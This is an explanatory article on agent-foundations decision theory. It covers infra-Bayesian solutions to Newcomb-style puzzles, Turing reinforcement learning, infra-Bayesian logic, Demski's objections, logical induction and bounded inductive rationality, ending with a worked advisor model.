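Hypotheses in reinforcement learning cannot directly express "Omega already knows what I will do". Kosoy gets the same effect with a credal set.

1. The state of the environment includes Omega's prediction, which the agent can't see.
2. The set allows any prediction at all.
3. Omega fills the closed box or leaves it empty according to the prediction.
4. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the environment moves to a state of infinite utility.

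The fourth step ensures that a false prediction can never be the worst case. Without it, the agent would take both boxes, because Omega could leave the closed box empty whatever the agent did. Taking one box would then guarantee nothing, and taking both would guarantee \$1,000.

| Agent takes | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | \$1,000,000 | ∞ | \$1,000,000 |
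| Both boxes | ∞ | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The agent therefore takes one box. The infinite utility doesn't conflict with anything the agent will observe, because Omega never makes a false prediction.

Filan thought this looked like a hack, and Kosoy said she had introduced it as an ad hoc device. She and Appel then found a more natural version, in which the set of distributions over what happens after a false prediction is empty. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent makes the same choices as before. But under the hypothesis, a false prediction is now a contradiction rather than an event with a very large reward.

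### Blackmail and a coin toss

Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) develops this idea with bounded losses instead of utilities, so the agent minimises its greatest expected loss. Probabilities may add to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of a contradiction. The shortfall adds nothing to the expected loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome but not an infinitely good one.

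XOR blackmail is a problem in which contradictions occur with a probability between 0 and 1. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cost its owner \$1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay him. He sends a letter demanding \$1,000 if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay.

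An owner who would pay receives the letter whenever there are no termites, and loses an average of 0.99 × \$1,000 + 0.01 × \$1,000,000 = \$10,990. An owner who would refuse loses only the \$10,000 that termites cost on average. Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, recommends paying, because owners who get the letter and pay don't have termites. It also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory correctly recommends refusing to pay the blackmailer, but wrongly recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

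The infra-Bayesian owner considers both predictions for each policy. Suppose she plans to pay, but the blackmailer expects her to refuse. The letter then arrives only if there are termites, and paying contradicts the prediction, so 1% of the probability goes missing. The other 99% involves no loss. If the blackmailer correctly expects her to pay, her expected loss is \$10,990, so this is the worst case for paying. If she plans to refuse, her expected loss is \$10,000 under either prediction, so she refuses.

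In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for \$100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent \$10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains an average of 0.5 × \$10,000 − 0.5 × \$100 = \$4,950, and one that would refuse gains nothing. Both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing, because once the coin has landed heads, paying loses \$100.

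Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent plans to pay and the predictor expects it to refuse. Heads then leads to a contradiction, and on tails the agent receives nothing. Gelb's version values the contradiction as highly as the best ordinary outcome, \$10,000, so this case is worth \$5,000. A correct prediction is worth \$50 less, so it is still the worst case. If the agent plans to refuse, its worst case is a correct prediction and a gain of zero, so it plans to pay.

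The infra-Bayesian agent also carries out the plan after seeing heads. If the predictor expected payment, tails would have contributed \$5,000, and the infra-Bayesian update keeps this amount as the constant paired with that possibility. An agent that updated each distribution separately would lose this constant and refuse to pay.

In the comments on Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022), a reader asks why not simply combine Bayesianism with updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that looks best in advance. The reply is that the main difference is realizability, which seems right. A Bayesian who knows exactly how the predictor responds to each policy can work out the same averages and make the same choices, so these puzzles alone are no reason to prefer sets of distributions over single ones. Infra-Bayesianism contributes a way to express the puzzles in ordinary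 reinforcement-learning terms, as hypotheses that an agent could learn by playing repeatedly.

Gelb's models are more definitions than practical algorithms, because the state includes the predictor's forecast of the agent's entire policy. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a ten-step game has 1,023 histories at which the agent acts, and so about $10^{308}$ policies.

### Choices in situations that never arise

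The method fails on one version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Omega fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. The best plan is to take only the second box when it is full, since an accurate Omega then fills it and the agent gets \$1,000,000.

However, the agent's hypothesis also allows Omega to predict wrongly that the agent would take both boxes, and to leave the second box empty. The agent then sees an empty box, takes the \$1,000 from the other one, and never has a chance to prove Omega wrong. The best plan therefore has the same worst case as always taking both boxes, \$1,000, so the agent has no reason to prefer the plan that would earn a million.

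The method works if Omega's decision depends on what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box. Suppose Omega leaves the second box empty only if it predicts that the agent would then take both boxes. The agent plans to take only the second box if it is empty, and both if it is full. An empty box would make Omega's prediction wrong, so the box must be full, and the agent takes both boxes and collects \$1,001,000.

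Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. The version with the empty box breaks this rule without harming the agent, because the agent's plan for the probability-zero situation protects it.

One can read pseudocausality as a test of whether a problem is fair. Some such test is necessary, since Omega could always punish agents of one particular type. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a problem is fair if the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Kosoy's pseudocausality condition is stricter, and she said she wasn't sure whether to accept it or look for a way around it.

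She described two ways around it. The first assigns infinitesimal probabilities to situations that never happen, so that a false prediction about them still counts. This works but greatly complicates the mathematics. The second adds noise, a small chance $\varepsilon$ that the box is full whatever Omega predicts, so the agent sometimes sees a full box and can falsify a wrong prediction. A false prediction then has infinite expected utility, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

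The agent can supply the noise itself by letting a biased coin occasionally reverse its intended action. Omega predicts the intention before the toss, and the predicted intention and the coin together determine whether the box is full. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to intend to take both boxes and the coin then reverses the action, the box is full but the agent takes both boxes, which is a contradiction. With a 1% chance of reversal, the agent earns about \$990,000 on average. Learning algorithms often explore at random anyway, which might justify the noise, but Kosoy found no deeper reason for it.

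Bounded losses make repetition more important. Suppose the second box is full 1% of the time regardless of Omega's prediction, and the agent plans to take only that box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes when the second is full, Gelb's rule gives the plan a value of 0.99 × \$1,000 + 0.01 × \$1,001,000 = \$11,000. Always taking both boxes has the same worst case, so the agent still has no reason to choose the better plan in a single round. But each round with a wrong prediction removes 1% of the remaining probability. After 500 such rounds, less than 1% is left, and wrong predictions hardly affect the worst case. Gelb's theorem gives a condition under which the agent approximates the best decision over many rounds.

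### A computer in the environment

Leaving a computation's output open doesn't account for an agent's ability to run some programs and learn from the results. Kosoy proposes using these results through Turing reinforcement learning, which she first sketched in 2019 and described as rather half-baked. The agent treats a computer as part of its environment. Choosing a program to run is an action, and the output is an observation. The agent's prior includes the fact that the same program always gives the same answer.

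Hypotheses can refer to programs without specifying what those programs output. For example, a hypothesis might be that a lamp lights whenever a certain program returns 1. The agent can hold this hypothesis using little computation, even if the program takes a long time to run. The agent also decides which programs are worth running and when, whereas an ordinary Bayesian has to evaluate all its hypotheses as it goes along.

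Suppose numbers appear on a screen and a lamp lights up for each prime. Trial division, which checks possible divisors one by one, is a short program, so the agent can learn from a few small numbers that the lamp follows it. But trial division takes much too long for a fifty-digit number. A faster test exists, though its program is longer, so the hypothesis that the lamp follows it has a lower prior weight despite being equally true. Learning that hypothesis directly would therefore require many more observations.

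The agent can learn faster by running both programs on thousands of numbers in its spare time and finding that they agree. Together with what it knows about the lamp, this lets it predict the lamp quickly even for long numbers. Kosoy hopes to turn this into a theorem in which the number of physical observations needed depends on the complexity of the physical hypothesis, and the number of program runs needed depends on the complexity of the mathematical one.

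Here the agent infers by induction, without proof, that the two programs agree. Its evidence comes from numbers small enough for the slow program to finish, and a pattern in those can fail for larger numbers. For example, for every odd number $n$ from 3 to 339, $n$ divides $2^{n-1} - 1$ exactly when $n$ is prime, but 341 divides $2^{340} - 1$ even though it equals 11 × 31. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow for a few such exceptions, for instance by requiring the programs to agree on 99% of numbers.

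### Mugging with a digit of π

A variant of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a computation. For example, the predictor might use a new digit of π in each round, which the agent has no time to compute. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it is even, the predictor pays the agent \$10,000, provided he predicts that the agent would have paid after an odd digit. Refusing to pay seems easier to justify here than with a coin, because an odd digit could never have been even.

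Kosoy told Filan that Turing reinforcement learning deals with this case "in a rather elegant way", but didn't go through the steps. One possible reconstruction starts with an agent that has no computer. If its credal set leaves every digit open, the set includes the possibility that all of them are odd. In that worst case, paying loses \$100 a round, so the agent refuses to pay. It avoids false certainty about the digits but misses out on an average of \$4,950 a round.

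An agent with a computer can calculate the digits that are within reach. It will find that about half are even, and that none of the cheap programs it tries predicts which. It can then adopt the hypothesis that between 45% and 55% of the predictor's digits are even in the long run. Under this hypothesis, paying earns an average of at least

$$0.45 \times \$10{,}000 - 0.55 \times \$100 = \$4{,}445$$

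a round, so the agent plans to pay. It would do so even with a much vaguer hypothesis, because paying is better whenever more than about 1% of the digits are even.

The agent sticks to its plan after learning that today's digit is odd, even if its own computer confirms it. The computer's output is an observation like any other, and the update still accounts for what the policy earns when the digit is even, as it does for a coin. The argument assumes that the predictor doesn't choose the digits. A predictor with a faster computer could use only odd digits and collect \$100 every time, until the agent abandoned its hypothesis.

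Turing reinforcement learning is also the starting point for infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in 2021. Ordinary hypotheses describe the world from the agent's point of view, so they need rules for translating physics into what the agent sees. As an example of what can go wrong, Kosoy describes an agent with a towel over its camera, which might seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside. The agent searches that universe for places where its own source code is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. This requires beliefs about what programs output, which Turing reinforcement learning provides. Kosoy told Filan that physicalism adds nothing to the treatment of logical uncertainty as such. The theory is still changing. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*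 page lists a 2023 criticism by David Matolcsi of its "monotonicity principle", which roughly prevents an agent from preferring that a computation not run. The page also lists a non-monotonic version that Marcus Ogren published in 2025.

### "And" and "or" for credal sets

Turing reinforcement learning does not use formal logic, but credal sets support logical operations. If two hypotheses are both true, the true distribution lies in both sets, so "and" corresponds to their intersection. "Or" corresponds to their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. The empty set represents a contradiction, as it does after a false prediction in Newcomb's problem.

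Ordinary logic is a special case of infra-Bayesian logic that represents each statement as the set of all probability distributions that assign it probability 1. The intersection of two such sets contains the distributions that assign probability 1 to both statements, and the convex hull of their union contains those that assign probability 1 to at least one of the statements being true.

For other credal sets, "and" does not always distribute over "or" as it does in classical logic. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that a coin is fair, $H$ that it always lands heads and $T$ that it always lands tails. "$H$ or $T$" is the convex hull of $H$ and $T$, which contains every possible bias, including one half, so "$F$ and ($H$ or $T$)" is the same as $F$. But $F$ contradicts both $H$ and $T$, so "($F$ and $H$) or ($F$ and $T$)" is a contradiction.

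Kosoy hoped this logic would give designers a language for writing hypotheses. A prior could then favour hypotheses with short formulas, as Solomonoff's favours short programs. She described infra-Bayesianism as a synthesis of inductive and deductive reasoning. She also hoped that reasoning in this logic might be easier to compute than in classical logic, where deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete even for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not". She had not proved that it is easier, and for one restricted kind of credal set she has only conjectured that an efficient method exists.

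The sets "heads has probability 0.5" and "heads has probability 0.51" have an empty intersection, although a tiny change would make them identical. "And" is therefore discontinuous, which is awkward for a theory that has to tolerate small errors. One remedy is to let probabilities sum to less than 1. The agent can then assign 0.5 to heads and 0.49 to tails, the most that both hypotheses allow, and treat the remaining 0.01 as the probability of a contradiction.

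This repair works for a finite list of outcomes but not for a continuous range. If two hypotheses are each certain of an object's exact position, and those positions differ even slightly, combining them gives a complete contradiction because they have no probability in common. The contradiction disappears entirely once the positions coincide. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, a 2023 article from a research programme in which Kosoy supplied ideas, reports that none of the mathematical settings it tried made every operation behave well. Kosoy notes that another kind of infradistribution makes "and" continuous, though each kind has its own advantages. LessWrong lists no later post devoted to the logic, so for now it is a promising idea whose formulas have no settled meaning.

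### Demski's objections

Demski doubts that infra-Bayesianism covers every way that thinking changes beliefs. An infra-Bayesian agent changes its beliefs only by updating on an observation. Demski favours radical probabilism, the view that a rational agent can change its probabilities without observing anything, as long as the changes obey certain coherence rules. For example, people sometimes sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer opinion but no new evidence that they could name.

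Kosoy replies that an unexplained change of this kind is equivalent to an update on secret evidence. In Turing reinforcement learning, this evidence comes from computations. If the agent ran a program and updated on the result, someone who looked only at its beliefs about the physical world would see them change for no apparent reason.

Demski accepts the equivalence but wants a theory that doesn't have to specify where the secret evidence comes from. Logical induction provides one by requiring that no trader from a certain class can make unlimited profits from the agent's beliefs. Kosoy asks why an agent should care about trades that nobody can offer it. Demski agrees that this is a weakness, but defends the approach because betting arguments have led to many properties that seem desirable for other reasons.

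They also discussed whether an infra-Bayesian agent could imitate a radical probabilist. It could run a program that reasons like a radical probabilist and use a hypothesis whose only content is that the program's answers are right. Kosoy is fairly sure this is always possible in principle. A prior containing only such opaque hypotheses would require far too much data and computation, so she suggests combining them with hypotheses whose structure the agent can examine.

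Demski's other objection uses the Troll Bridge problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent. The logic is consistent, so crossing is safe. But suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if it could also prove the opposite, in which case its logic would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and it doesn't cross.

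An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to believe everything it can prove, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Kosoy asked Demski for a case in which ignoring logic in this way would make her agent do badly, and he didn't think he could give one. He expects such an agent to cross the bridge eventually, after discarding any hypothesis under which it shouldn't. But he objects that this wouldn't explain how an agent that does reason logically should avoid the mistake. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with a version of infra-Bayesian logic, but didn't know what the result would be.

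Kosoy and Demski disagree partly because they want different things from a theory. Kosoy starts from a guarantee about reward and asks which methods achieve it, while Demski wants to understand what good reasoning about mathematics looks like. In 2019 Demski also objected to relying on many repetitions of the same puzzle, since a person who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through possible games before playing any. Kosoy answered that the agent must still learn the rules from experience, and offered Turing reinforcement learning as an account of the thinking that follows.

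Demski's most practical question is how much computation updating takes. The abstract theory assumes that the agent can update exactly, but real learning systems search for good hypotheses and find only approximate ones. Uncertainty about what a longer search would find is itself logical uncertainty, and the theory doesn't cover it. Kosoy hopes that some class of hypotheses is both expressive enough to be useful and small enough for an efficient algorithm with a proven regret bound. Decision processes with a few states are too limited, and the class of all short programs with a fixed polynomial time limit is too large. She thinks the existence of a class between these two best explains the success of deep learning. She and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for certain bandits, but the hypotheses in those bandits don't refer to programs.

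## Logical induction and other accounts of logical uncertainty

Philosophers have worked on how to assign probabilities to unproved statements since at least 1967, when the statistician Leonard Savage asked how a person should bet on a remote digit of π.

### Three philosophical accounts

Suppose a certain digit of π is a 7, but Ann, who hasn't computed it, gives this a probability of 0.1. She would then accept \$0.10 for a ticket that pays \$1 if the digit is a 7. Anyone who has computed the digit can buy the ticket and be certain of taking \$0.90 from her. By the standard betting argument for the axioms of probability, Ann is therefore irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the buyer only has to know one logical fact that she doesn't.

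Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard in 1967. A set of bets shows that Ann is irrational only if it loses in every case that is still possible as far as she knows. Before she computes the digit, all ten values are possible for her, so she can give each a probability of 0.1. Once she has worked out that it is a 7, she must give 7 a probability of 1. This standard constrains people less the less they have worked out. Before computing the digit, Ann could also be 99% sure, for no reason, that it is a 3, and no bet would lose in all ten cases.

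Haim Gaifman (2004) ties the requirement to what a reasoner with limited resources can work out. He restricts the sentences and inferences that count, and Ann's probabilities have to respect only the proofs that stay within those limits. They must respect a short proof even if she hasn't looked for it. But somebody has to set the limits. If the limit is 1,000 steps, Ann must be certain of a sentence whose proof takes all 1,000, but she need not be certain of a conclusion that follows from it in one more easy step.

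Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane keep the axioms, accept that Ann is incoherent, and measure how incoherent she is. They compare the amount a bookie could take from her for certain with the size of the bets. In a simple version of the measure, Ann loses \$0.90 on a \$1 ticket if the digit is a 7, so she scores 0.9. If it isn't a 7, the bookie can sell her a worthless ticket for \$0.10, so she scores 0.1. However, nobody can calculate her score without knowing the digit, so she can't use the score to choose her probability. Someone who guesses the digit correctly by luck and is certain of it also gets a perfect score of 0.

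All three accounts help a little with an advisor whose answers the agent can't check. Hacking and Gaifman let the agent give an answer a probability of 0.9 without being irrational, and Seidenfeld and colleagues can describe how far off that is. But the agent could equally well have chosen 0.4, and none of them explains how it should learn which number is better.

### Prices for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as similar in spirit to Hacking's approach. Both limit which bets count against a reasoner, Hacking's approach by what the reasoner knows and logical induction by how much computation it takes to find the bets.

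Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language. The price is the probability it assigns to the sentence. Anyone may buy shares from the reasoner or sell shares to it at that price, and each share is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover slowly produces a list of proved sentences. For example, by day $n$ it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The reasoner tries to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

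A trader is a program that takes the day number $n$ and outputs a strategy for buying and selling shares based on the prices so far. An efficient trader does this in time polynomial in $n$, so it can run for longer each day.

A sentence that hasn't been proved or disproved could be true or false, so on a given day the trader's holdings have one possible value for each assignment of true and false that fits what the theorem prover has listed. A trader exploits the market if, over time, these possible values are bounded below but not above, meaning that it can gain without limit while risking only a fixed amount. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

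### A trader that notices a pattern

Suppose a slow program outputs 1 on every input. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "the program outputs 1 on input $n$". Each $\phi_n$ has a proof, but the theorem prover takes far more than $n$ days to find it. Suppose also that on infinitely many days $n$, the market prices $\phi_n$ at \$0.70 or less.

Consider a trader that never holds more than one unsettled share. When it has none and the price of the day's sentence is at most \$0.70, it buys a share and waits for the proof. Each settled share brings a gain of at least \$0.30, and an unsettled one can lose at most \$0.70. After $k$ settled purchases, its holdings are worth at least

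$$0.30\,k - 0.70$$

dollars in every case that the theorem prover hasn't ruled out. This is never below −\$0.70, and it grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. (Traders must respond continuously to prices, so a real one would buy a fraction of a share at prices just above \$0.70.)

A market that meets the criterion therefore prices $\phi_n$ at \$0.70 or less on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any price below \$1, so the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ tends to \$1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every sequence of provable sentences that an efficient program can generate, however long the proofs are. The trader doesn't have to verify that the pattern holds, because the efficient traders include one for every simple pattern, and those that bet on false patterns lose money.

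Another of their theorems covers facts with no usable pattern. If no efficient method can pick out digits of π that are 7s more or less often than one time in ten, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" on day $n$ tends to 0.1. Suppose the price stayed at \$0.20. A trader could start with \$1 and sell shares one digit at a time, always risking a tenth of its wealth. It would gain 2.5% whenever the digit wasn't a 7 and lose 10% whenever it was. After 1,000 digits, 100 of them 7s, it would have

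$$1.025^{900} \times 0.9^{100} \approx 119{,}000$$

dollars, and it could never have lost more than its first dollar.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar argument to show that every price converges. If the price of a sentence kept moving between \$0.40 and \$0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining \$0.20 each time whether or not the sentence was true. The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability, and the limiting price of a sentence that has neither a proof nor a disproof is strictly between 0 and 1.

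An agent that has the advisor's source code can apply this to the sentence "the advisor's answer to question $n$ is right". If the advisor is right 90% of the time and no efficient method predicts its mistakes, the price tends to 0.9. If an efficient method can separate the questions the advisor handles well from the others, the prices come to reflect the difference. The agent doesn't have to check an answer when it receives it, but the theorem prover must eventually settle whether the answer is right. For the factors of a thousand-digit number, that could happen long after the agent has stopped running.

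### How the algorithm finds its prices

Prices depend on what traders do, and traders respond to prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show how a trader could exploit this, using the example of a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. Requiring trades to vary continuously with price prevents this, because a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must make no trade at some price in between.

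The same idea gives a safe price for any single sentence. If the trader still buys at \$1, the market can set the price at \$1, where buying can't make a profit. If the trader still sells at \$0, the market can set the price at \$0, where selling can't make a profit. Otherwise, the trader doesn't trade at some price. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once.

On day $n$ the algorithm then does the following.

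1. It adds another trader to those it already considers, from a list that includes every efficient one.
2. It limits how much each of them can lose, and combines their trades into those of a single "supertrader".
3. It searches for prices at which the supertrader can gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The supertrader's total gain is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. This means that no trader on the list can exploit the market, because if one did, its gains would eventually outweigh the limited losses of all the others, and the supertrader's gain would have no limit.

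### What logical induction leaves out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on the rate of convergence. The price of $\phi_n$ tends to 1, but an agent on day 1,000 cannot tell whether the price is accurate yet. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do.

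The search for prices is also extremely expensive. Trying every combination of whole-cent prices for just 20 sentences would mean checking about $10^{40}$ combinations.

Finally, a logical inductor only sets prices. It has no rule for choosing which questions to think about more or which action to take. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report a problem with the natural remedy of letting an agent choose whatever has the greatest expected utility according to the prices. It fails because it is hard to say what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the prices imply that following the advisor would end badly. The agent declines, so nobody finds out how following would have turned out, and a trader who thinks the prices are wrong can't make money from them. Occasional random actions would fix this, but Oesterheld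 and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomise.

### Testing hypotheses by their promises

The theory of bounded inductive rationality starts from decisions. In each round the agent picks one option from a list, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each round, so it doesn't have to describe the world.

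The theory requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. The agent must also have a reason to reject any hypothesis that infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate. This second requirement covers every hypothesis in some class, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. To test a hypothesis, the agent follows its recommendation in some rounds, subtracts the promised reward from the actual reward in each, and adds up the results. This total, the hypothesis's record, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

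The advisor game fits this setting if its payoffs are rescaled so that following correct advice gives a reward of 1, following wrong advice gives 0, and declining gives about 0.476. Suppose the advisor is right 60% of the time, the case in which the Bayesian with hypotheses of 0.9 and 0.4 failed. One hypothesis recommends following the advice and promises a reward of 0.59. As long as the advisor's mistakes are unpredictable, this hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always at least 0.59. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.59, which it can reach only by following most of the advice. Unlike a logical inductor, this agent never needs a proof that the advice was right, because it learns from the rewards.

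Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both demands by holding an auction among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promise or its balance, whichever is lower. The highest bid determines the agent's action and estimate. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises 0.9 when the reward is 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, and soon has too little money to win. Every account also receives a small allowance, so a hypothesis that has run out of money eventually gets another chance.

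In their example, hypothesis number $i$ gets an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Over a million rounds, the allowances for all the hypotheses add up to about 24. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed this, so it averages at most 0.000024 a round. But hypothesis number 1,000 receives only about 0.000014 over those million rounds. It would need roughly $e^{500{,}000}$ rounds to accumulate enough for a bid of 0.5, so this agent, too, may learn something useful far too late. If the allowance were $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$ instead, the hypothesis would need only about 60 billion rounds, but the limit on average overestimation over the first million would rise to about 0.003.

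The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the hypothesis class contains everything computable within a given time limit, no agent that covers the class can run within that limit. This resembles the argument that an agent can't fit inside its own hypothesis space, but the problem is less serious here because a hypothesis can recommend following a powerful advisor without being able to reproduce the advisor's reasoning.

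The theory also applies when rewards depend on predictions of the agent's choice. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another would give 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second. A logically omniscient agent cannot consistently choose the better option, because knowing its choice would make it choose differently. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 0.5 is always exactly right, so a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to get at least 0.5, which requires taking the first option almost every time. By the same reasoning, it learns to decline Omega's bets and to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

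Its main weakness is that it considers only the current round's reward and ignores how its choice affects later rounds. In a world with traps, it would test whatever promised the most reward and might fall into a trap it could never escape.

### Comparison with infra-Bayesianism

| | Infra-Bayesianism | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Sets of probability distributions | One number for each sentence | One estimated reward for each decision |
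| Guarantee | The lower expectation, if the truth is in the set; for some classes, a bound on regret after $T$ rounds | In the limit, prices that reflect every efficiently recognisable pattern | In the limit, an average reward as high as any reliable promise |
| Opponents | Any environment in the set, however much it can compute | Traders limited to polynomial time | Any environment, but only hypotheses of limited complexity |
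| Choice | Built in, for whole policies | Not included | Built in, for one round at a time |

An infra-Bayesian agent that leaves a digit of π open declines the earlier bet, which wins 20 unless the digit is a 7 and loses 1 if it is. An agent that trusts a mature logical inductor assigns probability 0.1 to a 7 and accepts. Accepting is the better decision for an ordinary remote digit.

If the person offering the bet has a much faster computer and offers it only on 7s, the inductor's theorem doesn't apply, because no efficient method picks out these digits. The agent that trusts a price of 0.1 then loses every time, while the infra-Bayesian agent loses nothing. A boundedly rational inductive agent may accept at first, but declining always yields the reward expected from it, so the agent eventually declines almost every time. Single numbers are therefore more useful than sets unless someone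 with more computing power might be choosing the questions, in which case sets are safer.

The guarantees also differ in how much they cover and how soon they apply. Logical induction covers every sentence of arithmetic but gives no useful bound on how long its prices take to become reliable. The infra-Bayesian regret bounds hold after a stated number of rounds, but they apply to bandits and small decision processes rather than to arithmetic.

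### Possible combinations

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a boundedly rational inductive agent from a logical inductor that randomises its actions. They also ask whether a stronger version of their criterion would make an agent's estimates obey the laws of probability, as a logical inductor's prices do. They don't discuss infra-Bayesianism, but it has an obvious place in their theory, because an agent can promise its lower expectation and expect to earn at least that much. Suppose an arm pays 1 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. The hypothesis "choose this arm, promise 0.39" earns at least 0.01 more than it promises per test on average, whatever probability in that range the environment uses. An agent that covers this hypothesis would eventually earn at least 0.39 a round, even if other hypotheses in its class were badly wrong.

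An infra-Bayesian agent could also use a logical inductor as a source of observations, much as an agent uses the computer in Turing reinforcement learning. It might adopt the hypothesis that, of the digits for which the inductor prices "this digit is a 7" at 0.1, between 5% and 15% are 7s in the long run. Under this hypothesis, the bet above has a long-run average of at least 16.85. The hypothesis would be false against the opponent who offers only 7s, and the agent would have to discover that from its losses.

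Kosoy and Demski discussed combining infra-Bayesianism with radical probabilism but did not produce a theorem. Appel and Kosoy's estimator also uses a market, but its bettors bet on the outcomes of the agent's actions, not on unproved sentences.

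## Modelling an advisor with a set of probabilities

An infra-Bayesian agent in the advisor game can use a credal set that limits how often the advice is wrong on some questions and sets no limit on the others. It doesn't need a hypothesis that reproduces the advisor's reasoning. The worked model below is an illustration that uses only standard parts of the theory but doesn't come from the literature.

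### Two topics

Suppose every question belongs to topic A or topic B, and the agent can tell which. On A, the advice is right with probability at least 0.9, whatever has happened before. On B, the agent assumes nothing. The credal set contains every distribution $P$ for which

$$P(h \text{ and the advice is right}) \ge 0.9\,P(h)$$

whenever $h$ is a history that ends with a question on A. An average of two distributions that meet this condition also meets it, so the set is convex.

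Following the advice has an expected value of $2.1p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the advice is right. The lower expectation is therefore 0.89 on A, where $p$ is at least 0.9, and −1 on B, where $p$ could be 0. The agent follows the advice on A and declines it on B. If the two topics are equally frequent, this guarantees the agent an expected average of at least 0.445 per question.

The set allows for very different advisors. On B, the advisor might guess, run a computation that the agent could never finish, or predict the agent and answer wrongly exactly when the agent would follow the advice.

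The agent's choice on B depends on the maximin rule as well as the set of distributions. On A, following is better than declining under every distribution in the set, so the agent would also follow under maximality. On B, neither option is better under every distribution, so maximality permits either.

If the questions are about arithmetic and the advisor is a deterministic program, each answer is either right or wrong, so the probability of 0.9 has to come from how somebody picks the questions. The condition holds if they draw A questions at random from a pool on which the advisor is right 95% of the time, but not if they pick questions they know it gets wrong. The agent could instead assume only that at least 90% of the advisor's answers to A questions are right in the long run, but then the 0.89 is a long-run average and guarantees nothing about any single answer.

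### A Bayesian who assumes one accuracy

A Bayesian agent could instead assume that the advisor has one fixed accuracy on all questions, and initially treat every accuracy as equally likely. Over the first 1,000 questions, half on each topic, the advisor is right 90% of the time on A and 80% on B. The Bayesian's estimate settles near 0.85, so it follows the advisor on every question and earns about 785, compared with 445 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

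Then the advisor's answers on B become consistently wrong. Following all the advice now loses an average of 0.055 a question, and the Bayesian's estimate drifts down towards 0.45. Once the estimate drops below 0.476, the Bayesian declines all advice, including advice on A that is worth 0.89 a question. Because it no longer follows any advice, it never discovers that the advice on A is still good.

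The Bayesian agent takes about 14,300 further questions to reach this point. After $R$ right answers out of $N$, its total reward is $2.1R - N$, which is zero exactly when $R/N$ equals the threshold of 1/2.1. So it stops following the advisor only when its total reward has fallen back to zero. Over the same 14,300 questions, the infra-Bayesian agent earns a reward of about 6,400.

A slightly better Bayesian, one that estimated the advisor's accuracy separately for each topic, would avoid most of this. It would stop following the advisor on B after about 340 wrong answers, when it had lost its earlier profit on B, and would keep following the advisor on A. In total it would earn about as much as the infra-Bayesian agent.

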